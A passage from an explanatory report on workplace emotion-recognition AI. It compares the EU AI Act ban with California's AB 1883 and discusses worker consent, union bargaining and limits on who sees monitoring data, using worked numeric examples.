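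Stefanie Pethig and Julia Kroenung tested this preference in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (2023). Unemployed women chose whether a person or an algorithm would assess their chances of getting a job, and they were more likely to choose the algorithm when the person was a man rather than a woman. Their choices reflect what they expected from a male assessor, but don't show that the algorithm would have treated them better. The errors in emotion scores are a reason to doubt that it always would.

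Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021) that people accept tracking more readily when only technology does it, because they worry less about anyone thinking badly of them. An agent might therefore be happy with a private prompt to slow down or take a break, but if the software also sends its reading to a supervisor, a person is judging the agent again.

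## Can law, consent or bargaining change who benefits?

An employer that buys emotion AI normally decides what the software measures, who sees the results and what happens to workers with low scores. Bans, consent and collective bargaining can each take some of those decisions away from the employer. Bans prevent the most harm, but they rule out some uses that could help workers. Individual consent changes little, because few workers can safely refuse. Bargaining could win workers a share of the gains, but there is little evidence on whether it does.

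### What the EU forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The ban applies to employers as well as vendors and covers everything from recruitment to dismissal, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

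The ban applies only to software that uses biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. This data can come from faces, posture, voice or typing rhythm, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). The words in a message are not biometric data, so CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists sentiment analysis of written text among the uses that remain legal.

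The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but national regulators are likely to follow them. Their examples of illegal use include call centres that track agents' anger by webcam or voice, software that monitors the emotional tone of video meetings, and supermarket cameras that check whether staff are happy. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes the same call-centre example in its list *Prohibited practices*.

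Software is still allowed to detect a smile or a raised voice, as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. A vendor could therefore keep selling a similar product by replacing an agent's "friendliness" score with one for pitch, pace and pauses, and arguing that the software only measures sound. A regulator might reject that argument, but if it succeeded, agents would still have to feign friendliness to score well.

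The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft. General stress monitoring and software that looks for burnout do not qualify either. The ban therefore covers wellbeing analytics that infer emotions from cameras or body sensors, which employers often present as a benefit for staff. Workers probably lose little, because the evidence that such tools improve wellbeing is weak.

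Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so a haulage firm can still use a camera that detects a driver's eyes closing. A call centre can analyse its customers' voices. It can even analyse its agents' emotions for personal training if it does not share the data with HR, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

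The Dutch pension funds' software, which led agents to work harder at calming callers, would probably be legal under the EU's ban because it assessed only the caller's emotions. The ban protects workers from having their own feelings analysed, but does not stop employers from using emotion AI to get more emotional labour out of them.

In the earlier wage example, software costing $1,500 per agent cut each agent's pay by $2,000. A ban would cost the employer $500 per agent and save each agent $2,000. In the bonus example, a reliable score left both sides $1,000 better off, and a ban on scoring agents would take that gain away. An EU employer could still try to base the bonus on how the customer's voice changed during the call.

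The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the main changes do not affect this ban. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). It took effect on 27 July 2026 (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and added prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

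The Act classes much of the emotion AI that remains legal as high-risk. Makers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to meet their duties, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. One of those duties requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

No published study seems to have compared pay, stress or staff turnover in EU call centres before and after the ban. Call centres in Britain, where the Act does not apply to domestic employers, would make a useful comparison group.

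### California's broader ban

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). It also forbids them to collect neural data (measurements of the brain and nerves). A surveillance tool is any system, other than a person watching directly, that collects data on employees' activities, communications or behaviour. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a ban on predictions from biometric data, but the enacted text does not limit the ban to biometric data.

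The law covers public and private employers, including firms that hire through labour contractors. It gives no start date, but California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. This one should therefore apply from 1 January 2027.

The safety wording can be read in two ways. Employers may use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that any tool used for safety is legal, even if it infers emotions, or that a safety tool is legal only if it does not infer emotions or collect neural data. An earlier version of the bill clearly had the second meaning, but lawmakers removed the words that made it clear, which favours the first reading.

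The difference matters for products such as SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves to warn miners and drivers of fatigue. Employers can go on using it under the first reading, but under the second, California has banned a device that could prevent deaths and that the EU's emotion ban does not cover.

A separate exemption covers developing aircraft for US airspace, and products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. A defence company could not rely on this exemption to score the staff of an ordinary customer helpline.

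### Whether a $500 penalty is enough

An employer that breaks the law may have to pay up to $500 for each violation, but the text does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted a year of monitoring one agent as a single violation, the penalty would be at most a quarter of the $2,000 that the employer saved in the wage example. If it counted each of 220 shifts, the penalty could reach $110,000 per agent. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees and order an employer to stop, so the employer risks more than the penalty.

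The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Legislative analysts estimated that the commissioner's work would cost about $2.5 million a year. The prosecutors' general power to enforce the state's labour code lasts until 1 January 2029 unless lawmakers renew it.

The Senate removed the right of workers and unions to sue for damages. One remaining clause mentions an employee recovering the penalty, and California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue over some labour violations on the state's behalf. A court may have to decide whether workers can rely on either provision here.

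Lawmakers made many other changes before the bill passed.

| | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Emotion AI | First version covered only biometric and physical data | Covers any data |
| Inferences from a person's walk | Banned | Not covered |
| Inferences about union activity or other protected activity | Banned | Not covered |
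| Inferences about religion, disability or other protected status | Banned | Not covered |
| Facial recognition | Banned except for unlocking devices and doors, later banned only as a basis for discipline or firing | Not covered |
| Private lawsuits | Workers and unions could sue | Right removed |
| Labor Commissioner | Had to enforce the law | May enforce it |
| Penalty | $500 per employee for each violation | Up to $500 for each violation |

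Most of these changes favour employers. Dropping independent contractors excludes many app-based drivers. The main change in workers' favour is the broader definition of emotion AI, which extends the ban to sentiment analysis.

### What supporters and opponents said

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and its arguments appear in *AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version. The federation argued that emotion AI can misread cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking as aggressive. It also said that the software MetLife and Humana used sent supervisors a report showing which agents had received the most prompts. If so, agents could not treat prompts such as the coffee cup on their screens as private advice.

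Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, pointed out that California's existing privacy law does not cover public employers or small companies. The law gives people rights to see their data and limit some uses of it, but it was written with customers in mind.

Business groups, including the technology association TechNet and the California Grocers Association, called a blanket ban too broad. They wanted to keep tools that detect shouting, calls for help, unsafe driving or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They were more open to rules on how employers use the results, such as limits on using them to punish staff.

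Their examples count less against the enacted law than against the version they were criticising. Shouting is a sound and unsafe driving is conduct, so software can detect both without inferring an emotion, and the law's safety wording may allow this anyway. Flagging bad behaviour is a harder case because, although software that finds threats in a manager's emails judges conduct, many products combine this with a sentiment score. A vendor may have to separate the two before an employer can legally use the part that protects workers from bullying.

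Counties and cities also objected that public employees can already bargain and have legal protection against unfair dismissal. That protection is of little use to workers who do not know that software is scoring them.

### Chat messages and video calls under both laws

Suppose a company runs sentiment analysis on its staff's chat messages. The software labels the messages of one employee, Maria, as angry for a month, and her manager raises this in her performance review. The company also wants software to infer anger from Maria's face in video meetings.

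In the EU, Article 5(1)(f) bans the video software but not the chat software. Privacy law still applies to the chat messages, so the company needs a lawful reason to analyse them. From December 2027, it will probably also have to tell Maria before it uses such a tool to evaluate her. In California, both tools will be illegal.

The harm to Maria is much the same whichever tool the company uses. The EU's distinction also gives employers a reason to switch from video to text, which was already the most common input in the patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi studied. A call centre might transcribe its calls and analyse only the words, though a regulator could object that the text came from a voice.

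The two laws differ on several other uses as well.

| What the employer does | EU ban | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses the wording of staff chat | Not covered | Illegal |
| Reads emotions from staff faces on video | Illegal | Illegal |
| Infers anger from typing rhythm | Illegal | Illegal |
| Detects a driver's closing eyes | Not covered | Probably legal |
| Reads only the customer's emotions | Not covered | Unclear |
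| Gives agents private emotional feedback for training | Legal under conditions | Probably illegal |

The California text refers to tools used "on employees" but to the emotions of "an individual", so a court might have to decide whether it covers tools that read only the customer's emotions. The last row shows a drawback of the California law, which has no exception for results that only the worker sees, although private feedback is one of the uses most likely to help workers. An agent could still buy a private feedback tool personally.

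### Why a signature may not mean consent

Another option is to let each worker decide. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, explored this with 15 people from 10 organisations in the US, UK, Canada and India. In six sessions of about 90 minutes, participants discussed a fictional app called Amellio, which collects data from a worker's computer and a wearable sensor and reports on wellbeing to that worker. Using the app is voluntary, but managers encourage it.

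The researchers used Planned Parenthood's definition of consent, which says it should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Planned Parenthood is a US sexual health organisation. Participants compared Amellio with this standard, then discussed three possible improvements: a better consent form, a conversation with a manager and a developer, and a government policy on employees' health data.

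Most of the obstacles to consent came from the job rather than the consent form. Participants pointed out that an employer controls people's income and, in the US, often their health insurance. Several thought that encouragement from a manager would feel like pressure. One mentioned warehouse workers who had probably agreed in writing to wear a tracking wristband, but who would have lost their jobs if they had refused. Workers at the call centre in Roemmich and colleagues' interviews faced the same choice.

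The conversation with the manager, meant to help workers ask questions, could make things worse. An autistic participant did not want to explain concerns about Amellio if that meant revealing their diagnosis. Another said that attending would single a worker out as having concerns. Participants suggested meeting in groups, or with someone who does not supervise the worker.

The technology created other obstacles to consent. Workers may not know what the software can infer, so they cannot judge what they are agreeing to. They often have to accept everything or lose the whole service, and few products let them withdraw easily later. A participant with union organising experience added that an employer who owns the computer might see that a worker had opened the app, even if the app's data were secure.

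One participant insisted that managers should not know who has signed up, and a simple example shows why. Suppose ten agents would score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 for cheerfulness. Each knows their own score, and the manager assumes that anyone who refuses would have scored the refusers' average. If all ten refuse, the manager assumes 55, so the five agents who would score 60 or more do better by agreeing. The average for the other five is then 30, so the agents on 40 and 50 agree too. This continues until only the agent on 10 still refuses, and the manager can infer that agent's score. Every agent was free to refuse, but nine agreed, mainly to avoid looking worse than they were.

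The participants' views may not be typical. They were all white or Asian, highly educated and knowledgeable about software, privacy or AI, and most worked in technology. They also discussed an imaginary product. Call-centre agents might know less about the software and have less freedom to refuse it, which would make meaningful consent even harder. Chowdhary and colleagues do not claim that their proposed improvements would work, and one participant warned that frequent requests for consent can lead people to click through them.

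In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board said that employees are unlikely to be able to consent freely to their employer's use of their data. EU employers therefore need another legal justification for most monitoring.

Consent also does little to give workers a share of the profit. One participant wanted to be treated "like a shareholder" in return for sharing data, with a benefit in proportion to what they gave up. Another thought the employer should instead give each worker $500 to spend on health, without learning how they spent it. Workers would then have a guaranteed benefit and lose no privacy, but the employer would get no data.

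### What unions and works councils can negotiate

Workers may be able to refuse emotion AI collectively when they cannot do so individually. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer with a works council, which employees elect, to get the council's agreement before introducing any technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can therefore ask for something in return for its agreement, such as limits on the data or training for staff.

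*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady, 2023) describes how worker representatives in Germany and Norway combined bargaining rights with data protection law to limit how employers used monitoring software. Unions in the US have no equivalent veto over such software, and only about 6% of private-sector workers there belong to one.

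American unions have won specific protections. Under its national contract with the Teamsters union, the parcel company UPS cannot dismiss a driver for a first offence based solely on GPS tracking data, unless the driver was dishonest. UPS keeps the benefits of tracking, such as better routes, but loses some of its power to punish drivers.

A similar clause for emotion scores could protect pay as well as jobs. In the wage example, pay fell because the software doubled the rate at which the employer dismissed agents who coasted. If a contract barred dismissals based on a score, that rate might not rise, and the employer would have less room to cut pay. Workers with a strong union are also better able to resist a pay cut directly.

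Few published agreements seem to mention emotion AI by name, and there seems to be little research on how monitoring agreements affect pay or stress. A comparison of call centres with and without such agreements would be hard to interpret, because employers that accept strong unions may also treat their staff better in other ways.

Workers also need to know that the software exists before they can bargain over it. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), Merchant reports that Newsom vetoed a bill requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. Another bill, which would have made employers tell workers about AI tools, stalled in committee.

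Unions could also bargain over money. A contract could give agents a fixed share of the savings from a new tool, or freeze bonus targets for a year after it arrives, which would delay the ratchet that managers described in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. These terms would matter most for tools that increase effort without scoring anyone, such as the pension funds' software, because neither the EU's ban nor a limit on discipline deals with unpaid effort.

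### Limits on who sees the data

An agreement or a law can also allow the software but restrict the results. Three common proposals affect the division in different ways.

| Limit | Employer's gains | Worker's gains | Worker's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worker sees the data | Possibly better-trained staff, but no new evidence for discipline or pay cuts | Private feedback, and skills to take elsewhere | Small if the data stay private |
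| Managers see only team averages | Can spot understaffed hours or a struggling team | Better staffing, if the employer acts on the averages | Someone in a small team may still be identifiable |
| No use in discipline | Keeps coaching, but not easier dismissals | Coaching with less fear | Loss of privacy, and managers may still form a bad opinion |

Team averages need a minimum group size, but even then a manager can sometimes work out one person's score. Suppose the minimum is five, and a team of six has an average mood score of 60, or 360 points. The next week one member is on leave, and the average for the other five is 64, or 320 points. If the five scored the same in both weeks, the absent colleague scored 40. Larger groups protect people better because more of the other members' scores change too, which makes the calculation less reliable. Reporting every three months instead of every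 week would also help. One participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study argued that averaging data is not enough to protect privacy.

Limits on using scores in discipline are hard to enforce, because a score can influence a decision without appearing in it. Newsom signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss people, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The bill takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires a person to corroborate a decision that relies mainly on an automated system.

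A low score can help a supervisor find that corroboration. Suppose an agent takes 800 calls a month and is rude on four of them. A supervisor who checks four calls at random has about a 2% chance of hearing a rude one. If a low emotion score leads the supervisor to check 200 calls, the chance rises to about 68%. The supervisor can then dismiss the agent over a real recording, even though the software chose whom to investigate, and a colleague who is just as rude but scores better keeps the job.

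Written rules may also fail in practice. In 2023, British MPs questioned Royal Mail after postal workers reported that managers were using data from handheld devices to press individuals to work faster. The company said this was against its policy. An agreement on emotion AI would be easier to enforce if worker representatives could inspect the log of who opened which scores and the employer had to delete the scores after a few weeks.
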